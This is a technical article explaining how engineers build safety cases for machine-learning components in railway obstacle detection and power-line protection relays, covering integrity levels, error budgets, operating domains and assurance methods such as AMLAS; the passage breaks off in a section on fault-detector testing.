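# Safety cases for machine learning in rail, power protection and other critical infrastructure

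## What a safety case is and what rail and power protection require

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write one for the people who must approve a system, such as railway signalling or a flight computer, before it goes into service. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), online guidance for British defence projects, uses the definition in a defence standard, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The argument connects a claim, for instance that a train will stop before it hits a fallen tree, to test results, design analyses and operating records. The claim covers only the stated use and environment, so evidence from a metro in a tunnel does little to support a claim about an open main line in snow.

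Machine learning makes such an argument harder to write. A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Railways and electricity companies are interested in these models because some of their tasks, such as recognising an obstacle in a camera image, are hard to write explicit rules for.

Safety engineers define harm as injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. An obstacle detector that reports a clear track while a car stands on the level crossing creates a hazard, whether or not a collision follows. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. No system has zero risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls a system safe once its risk is below a level that society tolerates. That level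 varies. The same aircraft, for example, may face different limits in commercial and military service.

Engineers express the limit for a particular hazard as a tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest acceptable rate of the hazard per hour of operation. The THR determines the safety integrity level (SIL) of the function that guards against the hazard. A SIL is a grade from 1 to 4 that sets how rare dangerous failures must be and how rigorously engineers must develop the function. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, gives the bands below. The last column converts them into years of continuous operation, at 8,760 hours to the year.

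| SIL | THR per hour and per function | Average time between hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ ≤ THR < 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ ≤ THR < 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ ≤ THR < 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ ≤ THR < 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |

The Alstom paper describes SIL 4 as one failure in 100,000 years, the strict end of the band. Even the lenient end is demanding for a single train, but it is less so for a fleet. A thousand trains that each run a function continuously at just under 10⁻⁸ hazards per hour would together produce about one hazard every eleven years. On the Copenhagen Metro, interlocking and speed control are SIL 4 functions, and door control is SIL 3.

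Some safety functions act only when something goes wrong. Each occasion when such a function has to act is called a demand. For these functions, IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets a probability of failure per demand instead of an hourly rate. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, gives the ranges as 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹ per hour.

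### A train and a fallen tree

Suppose a train is about to leave a station, and a tree has fallen across the line a few kilometres beyond the next junction.

The interlocking, the logic that prevents conflicting train movements, has to clear a train's route before the train may go. Track equipment detects which sections hold a train, using either an electrical circuit that the wheels short or counters that tally axles. The interlocking checks that the sections ahead are free, that the points (the movable rails at a junction) lie the right way and cannot move, and that no other train has a route across the junction. Then it clears the signal or sends the train electronic permission to run as far as a stated place.

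Train protection enforces that permission. An onboard computer calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time, and it applies the brakes if the train goes faster. Automatic train operation is a separate function that does the ordinary driving, including accelerating, holding a speed and stopping at the platform. Because it works within the limits that train protection enforces, a mistake in the driving software usually causes only a delay or an uncomfortable ride.

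None of this equipment detects the tree, because track circuits and axle counters are designed to detect trains. On most railways, the driver has to see the tree and brake.

The grade of automation describes how much of the work of running a train remains with people. At grade 1, a driver controls the train under the supervision of train protection. At grade 2, the system drives between stations while a driver watches the line. At grade 3, an attendant is aboard but nobody has to sit at the front, and at grade 4 there are no staff aboard. Metros have run at grade 4 for decades by using tunnels, fences and platform-edge doors to keep obstacles off the track. A main line with level crossings, embankments and farm animals cannot be closed off along its whole length, so a grade 4 train there needs a machine that can detect obstacles ahead. This task, called perception, is the obvious candidate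 for machine learning in train control.

### A fault on a power line

In *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025) describe a fault as an abnormal condition such as a breakdown of insulation or an unintended path for current. If a storm blows a branch against one conductor of a transmission line, a large current flows through the branch to the ground. This current can damage equipment quickly, start a fire or lower the voltage of the surrounding network.

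A protective relay at each end of a power line continuously measures voltage and current. A distance relay, one common type, divides voltage by current to obtain the impedance. During a short circuit, the voltage drops and the current rises, so the impedance falls. Since the impedance of a line grows with its length, the value also indicates roughly how far away the fault is. If the impedance is inside a region that engineers have set in advance, the relay sends a trip signal to a circuit breaker, a switch strong enough to interrupt the fault current. The breakers at both ends then open and disconnect the line. For a fault between one conductor and the ground, many systems disconnect only that conductor and reconnect it typically less than a second later, by which time the fault has usually gone.

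Protection engineers judge a relay by four properties:

- Dependability is the ability to trip whenever there is a fault that calls for it.
- Security is the ability not to trip when nothing calls for a trip. The word does not refer to cybersecurity here.
- Selectivity is the ability to disconnect only the faulty part of the network, so that everyone else keeps their supply.
- Speed is how soon after the start of the fault the trip signal goes out.

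Improving one of these properties tends to worsen another. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by specialists from the relaying committee of the engineering association IEEE, notes that a more secure relay tends to be slower or less sensitive, and that a faster one tends to trip falsely more often. The report also describes a failure of dependability in Colombia. A fault at a 115 kV substation blacked out part of the network, and the relay at the far end of one line into that substation did not trip. The relay's readings did not match the line length in the protection study. The utility corrected the length to 6 km and had to work out new settings.

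A train can usually reach a safe state by stopping, but a power line has no equivalent. Leaving a faulty line connected is dangerous, but disconnecting a healthy one shifts its load onto neighbouring lines, which can cause further trips in a strained network.

### Training a model and counting its errors

A conventional relay is a classifier with two classes, fault and no fault, as PSRC points out. Engineers use physics and experience to choose the quantity it measures and the threshold. In supervised learning, the kind of machine learning most relevant here, an algorithm derives the equivalent of that threshold from data. Developers collect examples, such as camera images or recordings of voltage and current, and label each with the right answer. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large image-recognition network has millions or billions of them. A loss function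 measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce that difference. Developers then measure the model's performance on test data they did not use in training.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A false positive is an alarm without a cause, such as a report of an obstacle on a clear track. A false negative is a missed event, such as a report of a clear track when a tree is on it. If 100 of the 10,000 images in a test set show an obstacle, a model that finds 90 of the obstacles and raises 50 false alarms is right on 9,940 images. Its accuracy is 99.4 per cent, but it misses one obstacle in ten. A program that always answered "clear" would reach 99 per cent. In power protection, the corresponding measures are the missed-trip rate, which is the share of decisions during a fault that produce no trip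 and is low when dependability is good, and the false-trip rate, which is the share of decisions without a fault that produce a trip and is low when security is good.

Both the Alstom paper and the National Academies compare accuracy figures with the SIL table. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues put the usual target for AI models at 80 to 99 per cent accuracy. The American committee observes that an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, whereas safety standards provide for failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The gap is real, but accuracy counts errors per decision, while a THR counts hazards per hour. A system that classifies ten camera images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and at an error rate of 1 per cent, 360 of them would be wrong. Many of those errors would disappear in the next image, but others would last as long as the fog or odd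 angle that caused them, and these persistent errors are the ones that could lead to a collision. To judge whether a system meets a SIL, an assessor therefore needs to know how often demands arise and how the errors cluster, as well as how accurate the system is.

PSRC similarly calculates that a protection scheme with 99.9 per cent accuracy would still cause dozens of wrong or missing operations every day across the thousands of networks in a major grid, far more than existing relays cause.

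### What the standards assume about software

Each industry adapts IEC 61508 to its own needs. European railways use EN 50126 for the life cycle of a system from concept to disposal, EN 50129 for safety-related signalling electronics and EN 50716 for software. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, approved EN 50716 in October 2023 to replace EN 50128. CENELEC's *Bahnanwendungen* (2023), the German edition of EN 50716, allowed EN 50128 to remain in use until 30 October 2026. That date has passed, so EN 50716 is now the current software standard.

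These standards treat software differently from hardware. A sensor wears out or breaks at random, and engineers can estimate from records how often that happens. A programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise. For software, a SIL therefore mainly prescribes working methods, which become stricter as the level rises. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the English text of EN 50716, sets out stages from requirements through architecture, component design, coding and integration to final validation, with listed input and output documents. Verification checks that the product meets its written requirements, while validation checks that it does what its users need. The IET explains that conventional standards do not accept testing alone for a complex computer system and also require analysis of the design, for example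 by tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it.

The procedure depends on having a specification to check each piece of software against. Engineers can write one for an interlocking. The rule "Signal A must not show proceed while section B is occupied" is either true or false in every state of the system, and a reviewer can find the lines of code responsible. A reviewer can't check "the system must detect any obstacle on the track" the same way, because nobody knows how to define an obstacle in terms of pixels. The National Academies conclude that the specification of a learned component is in effect its training examples. That specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every combination of inputs the system might meet.

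As a result, several familiar checks are much less useful. A reviewer who inspects a trained network finds millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Code coverage, the share of a program that the tests have run, also means little, because a typical network performs much the same arithmetic on every image. A handful of test images can therefore run nearly all the code and show almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image.

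Specifications for ordinary software have gaps too. The IET's example is a rule that a vehicle must not pass a red light, which doesn't cover a broken signal or a police officer waving traffic through. When conventional software does the wrong thing in such a case, an engineer can trace the behaviour to the rule and fix it, but with a trained model it may be hard to tell which case was missing or why the model answered as it did. Much of the software around the model, including the training program, is ordinary code that engineers can check in the usual way. The learned parameters are the difficult part, and researchers have published methods for arguing their safety from other kinds of evidence.

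### Where the two industries use machine learning

Interlocking logic remains conventional. Railway engineers call it vital, meaning that its failure could cause a collision or derailment. Its rules are explicit, so engineers can check them. Replacing them with a trained model would remove that ability and bring little benefit. The same reasoning applies to the core of train protection.

Perception is different because there is no good conventional program for a trained model to replace. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues nevertheless report that railways currently apply AI only where safety does not depend on it, and that the required integrity levels rule it out for tasks such as obstacle detection. Production-grade models exist for recognising trackside signals in images and classifying damage to wheel treads, but railways have no accepted basis for relying on such a model alone for a safety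 function.

Machine learning has advanced furthest in maintenance. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi, 2026) lists AI-based condition monitoring on traction units, doors, brakes, pantographs (the arms that collect current from the overhead wire) and track. It also reports that operational use of deep learning, which relies on many-layered neural networks, is still limited, which suggests that much of the deployed monitoring uses simpler methods. Most of these systems fall outside the strict standards because they monitor equipment, such as brakes, without controlling it. That can change if an operator inspects wheels less often because a model is monitoring them, since a crack that the model misses then becomes a safety matter.

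European standard-setters have left this division in place. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to EN 50716 on AI and machine learning, went out for comment in April 2026 and is listed for publication in April 2027. The Estonian standards body's entry for the draft, EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), describes broadly editorial changes. The amendment would add examples of AI in non-safety-critical areas and clarify the rules for software tools, but would not change the fundamental requirements for safety functions. The stated reason is that standards for verifying and validating AI in fields such as rail are still immature. As of December 2026, EN 50716 therefore makes it no easier to use a trained model in a safety function than it did in 2023.

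Power protection uses neural networks somewhat closer to the equipment. PSRC describes one in a commercial relay product that helps decide when a line may close again after a trip. When breakers disconnect one of the three conductors, the electric field from the other two can sustain a weak secondary arc on it. Closing the breaker while this arc is burning brings the fault back and leads to a final trip. The network, which PSRC illustrates with nine artificial neurons, uses the voltage on the open conductor to detect whether the arc is still burning. Its developers trained it mostly on simulations, but also on many real fault recordings from customers.

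Two features of the design limit the damage an error could do. The network affects only the timing of reclosing, after a relay has already cleared the original fault. The relay also combines the network's output with conventional calculations on harmonics and voltage angles, which reduces the risk if the network misses an arc. In one recorded case, detecting the end of the arc could have cut the time the conductor was open from 1.2 seconds to 0.5.

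The other application that PSRC lists as already in use helps engineers choose relay settings and never makes a trip decision. It is an optimisation program based on fuzzy logic and simulated evolution, and counts as AI in a broad sense. After the Colombian blackout, it proposed new settings for the relay that had failed to trip. It scored them at 50.2 per cent on its own performance measure, against 27.8 per cent for conventional settings. Engineers reviewed the proposed settings and added a 100-millisecond delay to the zone of protection nearest the relay before adopting them.

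Almost everywhere, relays built on physical principles still make the trip decision. Oelhaf and colleagues reviewed 119 studies of machine learning for protection and disturbance management and found that models often reach high accuracy on simulated data but are insufficiently validated under real conditions. Real data are scarce because faults are rare. PSRC cites about 2,000 faults on 620,000 km of Chinese high-voltage lines, which it calculates as one fault a year for every 310 km.

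PSRC also doubts whether a better classifier is the right remedy for an occasional relay failure. It questions why a model that uses the same measurements as the existing relay would separate faults from normal operation any better, and why abstract patterns with no clear link to the physics would hold in conditions outside the training data. These objections are strongest where conventional relays already work well and weaker for high-impedance faults, such as a broken conductor lying on dry ground. Such faults can endanger passers-by or start a wildfire, but they draw so little current that an ordinary relay may not detect them. A project at New York State Electric & Gas demonstrated a neural network for detecting these faults in 1991, but PSRC still listed the application as emerging in 2023.

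## Define the function, its limits and the claim to be proved

A model that labels images can cause harm only through the system that acts on its labels, so a safety case has to start with that system, such as a train or a protection scheme. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, describes the approach of EPSF, the French rail safety authority. EPSF authorises whole vehicles and whole fixed installations, and does not authorise a piece of equipment separately just because it contains a model. European law also requires that a new subsystem not reduce the overall safety of the railway. An applicant therefore describes the whole system, including how people operate and maintain it, and then identifies the model's inputs and outputs and what the train or a human operator does with the outputs.

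How a model's output is used determines how much safety depends on the model. If a driverless train reads trackside signals, nobody checks the reading before the train acts on it. If a model is used to detect cracks in rails, a maintenance engineer can inspect the rail and dismiss a false alarm, but has no reason to inspect a rail where the model missed a crack. Human review therefore protects much better against false alarms than against misses.

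In *Artificial intelligence* (2023), an internal EPSF working group presented the authority's position as initial thoughts and stated that the authority had no expertise in machine learning. The group's example of an obstacle detector is still useful.

### Which errors matter

In the example, a camera films the track ahead and a model assigns the scene to one of six classes: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train carries on if the track is clear and makes an emergency stop for a human, animal, tree or rock. If there is smoke, it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, presumably to avoid stopping beside a fire.

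A classifier with six classes can mistake one class for another in 30 ways. Twelve of these errors confuse one solid obstacle with another, such as a tree with a rock, and the train brakes either way. The other 18 change what the train does.

| On the track | Model's output | Train's reaction | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid obstacle | A different solid obstacle | Emergency stop | None |
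| Solid obstacle | No obstacle | Carries on | Collision |
| Solid obstacle | Smoke | Accelerates | Collision at higher speed |
| Smoke | Solid obstacle | Emergency stop | Train stops near a fire |
| Smoke | No obstacle | Carries on | Longer exposure to smoke |
| Nothing | Solid obstacle | Emergency stop | Unnecessary stop |
| Nothing | Smoke | Accelerates | Usually none |

Boucault and colleagues conclude that the safety case needs two accuracy figures for the model, one for detecting that there is an obstacle and one for detecting that the obstacle is smoke. Accuracy over all six classes is a poor substitute because a model that often mistakes trees for rocks may score worse than one that occasionally mistakes a rock for smoke, even though only the second model would accelerate a train into a rock.

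The same test applies to a protective relay. Suppose a model identifies which conductor of a power line has a fault to ground. An incorrect identification doesn't affect safety if the breakers always open all three conductors, but it leaves the fault connected if they open only the conductor the model identified.

Boucault and colleagues also count an answer as accurate only if it arrives in time to be useful. On a main line this depends on distance, because a camera picks up a distant object gradually. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) therefore rejects a simple miss rate for main-line obstacle detection and proposes measuring the distance by which a system has detected a given percentage of obstacles. Detecting a tree at 300 metres is early enough for a train that can stop in 200 metres, but too late for one that needs a kilometre. The main hazard can therefore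 be defined as the detector reporting a clear track while an obstacle lies within the train's stopping distance.

Unnecessary stops also belong on the hazard list. Gabler and Hiremath's *Missing the Mark* gives the examples of a heavy freight train that cannot restart on a long, steep gradient and a passenger train that halts in a tunnel or on a viaduct. The horn and brake paper makes avoiding false stops the primary goal and timely detection the secondary goal. That order may be sensible for engineers who need a train that can run, but a safety case has to set a separate limit for each hazard.

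### The operating domain

Boucault and colleagues propose that the applicant state the maximum speed, the range of light and weather, and any constraints on the operator or maintainer, both for normal running and for running with degraded equipment. The applicant must also guarantee that nobody uses the system outside these limits. The usual term in the literature for this set of limits is "operational design domain". VDE, a German electrotechnical association, initiated a specification on the subject, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, as part of safe.trAIn, a research project on driverless regional trains.

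A narrow operating domain can remove whole hazards from an object detector's task. In the AutomatedTrain project, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German programme for digital railways, automates trips between stations and sidings. The trains carry no passengers, travel at no more than 40 km/h and run under full supervision by ETCS, the European train protection system. Because ETCS keeps trains apart, the project can leave collisions between trains out of the requirements for object detection. The speed limit also helps because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With the same brakes, a train at 40 km/h stops in a ninth of the distance it would need at 120 km/h. The detector's safety case holds only within these limits, so it does not cover a train that has to move without full ETCS supervision.

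Conditions also combine, and a detector that copes with rain and darkness separately may fail on a rainy night. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, criticise the usual kind of operating domain because the number of combinations grows so fast. They prefer a model of a particular area that lists the hazards found there. This suits railways because trains keep to known routes. Union safety staff told them that learning a new route takes a driver weeks or months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam. A list for one route is shorter, but the combinations that occur there still have to be tested.

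### An error budget per demand

A THR is a rate per hour, and a detector can only miss an obstacle when there is one. The two are connected by a simple formula:

hazard rate = demands per hour × probability of a miss per demand

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) use a THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour for a driverless freight train that travels at up to 120 km/h. They justify this rate, the upper limit of SIL 3, by arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. Railway standards do not yet set a figure for this function, but Gleirscher and colleagues expect an official one to be no stricter. They assume two demands a day, or 2/24 per hour, counting both obstacles and periods when the camera data are degraded, for instance by dense fog or a covered lens.

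Dividing the THR by the demand rate gives the permitted probability of a miss: 10⁻⁷ ÷ (2/24) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per demand, or one miss in about 830,000 demands. This probability is inversely proportional to the demand rate.

| Demands on one train | Permitted miss probability | Equivalent to one miss in |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1,100 demands |
| One a week | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | about 60,000 demands |
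| Two a day | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | about 830,000 demands |
| One an hour | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 million demands |
| Ten an hour | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 million demands |

An operator can therefore reduce hazards by reducing demands on the detector. If a fence cuts demands from two a day to one a week, the miss probability can be 14 times as high for the same hazard rate. Building the fence may be easier than making the model 14 times less likely to miss. But if the operator moves the train to a line with more level crossings, and demands rise from two a day to one an hour, the same detector will result in twelve times as many hazards.

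The budget is far below the error rate of a single image classifier. In 2023, Gleirscher and colleagues concluded from published results that neither trained networks nor conventional image processing had a misclassification probability below 0.02. If every error became a missed obstacle, the rate would be about 17,000 times the budget. The camera takes many images per demand, so the gap narrows to the extent that later images correct errors in earlier ones. Even so, proving by testing alone that the system meets the budget would take millions of encounters.

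The model also has to share the THR with other equipment. In an example from conventional signalling, Gabler and Hiremath divide a THR of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for failing to detect a train equally among 70 units, including 60 axle counters and 8 interlocking units. Each unit gets about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. An obstacle detector needs a similar allocation for cameras, computers and communication links, though the shares need not be equal. In the design of Gleirscher and colleagues, classification errors dominate and sensor faults are insignificant, so the model could have most of the THR.

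The calculation is different for a relay because faults are rare. With one fault a year for every 310 km of line, as on the Chinese network mentioned earlier, a 100 km line has a fault about every three years. If the THR for a missed trip were also 10⁻⁷ per hour, the relay could miss one fault in about 370. But the relay makes decisions on healthy current all day, so the limit on false trips would be much harder to meet.

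### A small argument and an attack on it

With the hazard, the operating domain and the budget in place, engineers can write the top claim. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a statement about a property of something that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. For the freight train, the top claim could be that, within its operating domain, the detector reports a clear track while an obstacle lies within stopping distance less than once in 10⁷ hours. Three sub-claims support it:

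- The train meets no more than two demands a day. The evidence is a year of incident reports and track inspections from the line.
- The detector misses fewer than 1.2 in a million demands. The evidence is a set of test encounters recorded on the line or staged there.
- The train does not run outside the operating domain. The evidence is a series of tests of the speed supervision and of the sensor that detects fog.

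The argument connects them with the formula above, in which the demand rate times the miss probability is below the THR. The third sub-claim excludes situations for which nobody has measured either number.

A critic could accept all the evidence and still reject the claim if the test encounters don't reflect the conditions in which demands arise. Storms make obstacles more common by bringing down trees, and harder to detect by putting rain on the lens. Suppose storms take up 5 per cent of running time but produce 40 per cent of the demands, and the detector misses 0.5 in a million obstacles in ordinary weather and 10 in a million in a storm. If the engineers chose their test encounters in proportion to running time, the average is 0.98 in a million and the detector passes. Weighted by share of demands, the average is 4.3 in a million, more than three times the budget.

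More tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the wrong average. The engineers could weight the results by demand, or write a separate sub-claim for storms with its own evidence. They could also exclude storms from the operating domain, but then the train would need a reliable way to recognise a storm and a safe place to wait.

### AMLAS: an argument for each stage of development

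The sub-claim about missed demands needs a long argument of its own because it depends on the training data, the training process and the computer that runs the model. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides a structure for that argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages, each with a template that developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. Its example is a car that has to detect stop signs.

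1. **Scoping.** Developers take the safety requirements for the whole vehicle and work out what the component has to do, whatever technology it uses. They start from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps based on a careful and competent driver, and divide by the number of signs the car will meet. This is the same calculation as the error budget above. Allowing for the frame rate and the braking distance, they arrive at a requirement to detect any stop sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames. They also limit false detections to less than 1 per cent of frames and errors in a sign's position to 1.2 metres. This stage ties the model to a hazard.

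2. **Requirements for the model.** Developers translate these requirements into quantities that they can measure on a model, and justify the translation. In the example, they require a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and require the model to maintain it across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. This stage adds a claim that a model which meets the technical target also meets the safety requirement.

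3. **Data.** Developers argue that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The car in the example is for British roads but its images come from Germany, so they remove signs that Britain does not use. They also add synthetic images because the set contains too little heavy rain. The listed conditions have 1,728 possible combinations, and the data must represent every viable one. A separate set of verification data stays out of the developers' hands. This stage does some of the work that a review of the specification does for ordinary software.

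4. **Training.** Developers record why they chose a type of model, a training method and one candidate over another. Several candidates may meet the requirements with different balances between missed signs and false detections. The record lets a reviewer check that a decision made for cost or speed did not weaken safety.

5. **Verification.** An independent team tests the chosen model on unfamiliar and deliberately difficult images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. It can increase the fog until the model fails and compare that level with what the car will meet. For some models it can also prove mathematically that small changes to an image will not alter the answer, although such proofs do not yet scale to many industrial networks. This stage supplies the direct evidence about performance.

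6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the vehicle and repeat the tests there. In the example, the car's computer needs a smaller software library that stores the model's parameters less precisely, which may make the model worse. They also record the assumptions that later monitoring has to check. This stage connects test results from the laboratory to the system that people will use.

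Stage 2 is the weakest part of the example. Average precision combines the share of signs that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right, over a range of confidence thresholds. Suppose a detector finds nine signs out of ten in every frame, never finds the tenth, and raises no false alarms. If all signs appear in equally many frames, its average precision is 0.90, which meets the target. But the car would drive past one stop sign in ten without detecting it, and the original requirement applied to any stop sign. Paterson and colleagues do require developers to show that the threshold satisfies all three requirements from stage 1. A reviewer should check this step closely, because the later stages all measure the model against the translated target.

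Engineers have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and a wildfire alert. These cases show that people can use the method, but not that it prevents accidents. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, point out that the safety argument for the pedestrian brake became huge despite a very restricted operating domain, and that it is still unclear whether the argument is complete. Paterson and colleagues themselves list how to choose precise safety metrics and how to justify data requirements as open questions.

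### The Landscape of AI safety concerns

A developer can complete every AMLAS stage and still overlook a weakness typical of neural networks, because the method does not list such weaknesses. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) starts from the weaknesses instead, such as inaccurate labels and a lack of robustness. It calls them AI safety concerns, meaning underlying issues specific to AI that may harm a system's safety.

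The method has four steps. A team of safety engineers, AI specialists and railway experts lists the concerns that apply to the system. The team breaks each concern down into concrete goals and, for each goal, writes requirements that can be verified as either met or not met. Developers then measure the system against the requirements during development and operation, and change it until it meets them all.

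Schnitzer and colleagues apply this to the driverless regional train of the safe.trAIn project. They consider one component, a track detector that marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. Its score is the overlap between the marked area and the true track, divided by the area the two cover together.

The team first addresses inaccurate labels. For example, one person may mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track. The team requires written guidelines, a test for the people who label the images, and a manual check of a stated percentage of labels. It also requires developers to train one copy of the model on accurate labels and another on deliberately altered ones. The difference in their scores indicates how much labelling mistakes affect performance.

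Real pictures of accidents and near-accidents are scarce, so the team uses synthetic images, which the network may process differently. The team therefore requires the average score on real images to be close to the average on synthetic ones. Because the scores could be similar for different reasons, the team also compares the activity of the network's artificial neurons on both kinds of image.

For robustness, the team lists sensor noise, lighting, dirt on the lens, weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the image. Each condition has its own minimum score, based on its likelihood and severity. The team leaves out deliberate attacks because they were rated very unlikely in the project's risk analysis, a judgement that must be justified separately in the safety case.

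Separate thresholds are better than a single average because good results in sunshine cannot compensate for bad ones in fog. The requirement for synthetic images, however, compares averages, which would still match if a model did worse on real images at night and better on real images by day. The experts must also set every numerical threshold themselves, and Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not estimate the probability of harm. A team that meets all the requirements therefore still has to connect its scores to the error budget.

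By the end of the project, Zeller and Schnitzer had listed 22 concerns about the train's obstacle detection and identified suitable methods for most of them. They could not demonstrate that they had controlled four: the gap between synthetic and real data, unreliability in corner cases, uncertainty in the model's output, and changes in the data during operation. The project had not tried out the methods for uncertainty and changing data. The gap between synthetic and real data was harder to address, because they knew of no publication that had shown convincingly how to close it. These omissions are serious for an obstacle detector, since obstacles are rare and developers have to rely on synthetic images for many of them.

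### The dispute over numerical targets

Since neither method yields a hazard rate, some safety specialists question whether numerical targets are useful for machine learning at all.

Hunter and colleagues conclude that existing rail safety metrics are difficult to apply to machine learning. They interviewed eight railway professionals, including drivers, route designers and union safety staff, and found that most judged safety by past record, considering a line safe if it had run for a long time with few casualties. Serious accidents are rare, so casualty figures accumulate slowly, and a new line or a new kind of detector has none. Schnitzer and colleagues object that a conservative test of a complex operating domain would need an impractically large number of samples.

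Gabler and Hiremath, writing about Australian signalling projects, want to keep the targets. They agree that casualty figures come too late to justify a new technology. But they argue that railways still need a THR to state how much risk is tolerable, whatever technology they use, and SILs for the conventional equipment around a model. For the model itself, they would add safety performance indicators, measurable limits on particular errors. In one of their examples, a train protection system uses a camera to read marker boards beside the track. Engineers could install it without connecting it to the brakes and compare its readings with a database of the boards.

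Much of this disagreement disappears once the target is separated from the evidence. Hunter and colleagues' objection applies to accident statistics, whereas a THR states in advance what the railway will accept. Their small group of participants, recruited with help from the British drivers' union ASLEF, can show how practitioners think about safety but not that a numerical target is unworkable. Evidence is still scarce, however, and setting a target does not supply it. A presentation on the project, safe.trAIn (2025), noted that rail had no established tools and processes for AI-based perception.

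A trained model with fixed parameters makes the same mistake every time it receives the same image, whereas hardware fails at random. The model's miss rate therefore measures how often it receives images that it gets wrong while operating on the railway. The rate is meaningful only for that model in that operating domain, and it can change when the train moves to another line.

Gabler and Hiremath propose that the system should misread a marker board no more than 0.001 per cent of the time in any third of a second, and equate this with about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour. An hour contains 10,800 such intervals, and they divided by that number when they should have multiplied. If every interval contained a board to read, the limit would allow about 0.1 failures per hour, or about one every nine hours. Their figure would be right only if the train met one board every 10,800 hours, which is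 about 15 months of continuous running. The mistake shows that an indicator of this kind is no use in a safety case until engineers have established how often the demands occur, though it does not refute their case for numerical targets.

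## Find where the errors concentrate

A trained model repeats its mistakes when similar inputs recur, so its errors cluster in particular conditions. A failure concentration is a set of conditions, often rare, in which a model's error rate is far above its average. An obstacle detector may work well by day and badly at night. A fault detector may work at the substation that supplied its training data and give constant false alarms at the next one. An average error rate over all conditions hides both problems. It also makes redundancy look more effective than it is, because two cameras that cannot see in the dark fail together.

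Engineers can find where errors concentrate by grouping test results by type of error, phase of the event, location and physical condition, and reporting the worst group's result beside the mean. The most detailed measurements come from power protection, where a simulator can produce thousands of faults with known properties.

### Three detectors with almost the same score

*Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on PROTECT-90, a public set of 9,022 simulated faults on a 90 kV double-circuit line. Each simulation lasts one second and contains voltages and currents from eight relay locations. Every 2.5 milliseconds, a detector checks the latest 20-millisecond window of data for a fault.

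Three of the detectors learn from data. Boosted trees add up the results of many small decision trees, which use 304 quantities computed from the waveforms, such as peak current. Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of the same 304 quantities. A convolutional neural network applies small filters along the raw waveforms. A simple rule, included for comparison, responds when the currents in the three phases become unbalanced.

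Each detector scores every window and triggers a trip if the score exceeds a threshold. A common measure of detector performance is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of faults detected against the false-trip rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fault window scores higher than a randomly chosen window without a fault. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. All three learned detectors had AUCs above 0.999.

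A relay in service uses one threshold, however. Oelhaf and colleagues allowed one false trip per 1,000 windows without a fault, a budget of 10⁻³. On separate validation data, they chose the threshold that missed the fewest fault windows within that budget. On the test data, every detector met the budget on average, although 17 of the 60 individual runs exceeded it, by a factor of 1.9 at most. The researchers then sorted the windows into five conditions:

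- **Deep pre-fault:** the window ends at least 40 milliseconds before the fault begins.
- **Near pre-fault:** the window ends within the last 40 milliseconds before the fault.
- **Fault onset:** this is the first window that reaches the fault, and it may contain only a moment of it.
- **Developed fault:** these are the later windows, until the fault ends.
- **Post-clearing:** the window ends at least 20 milliseconds after the fault has gone.

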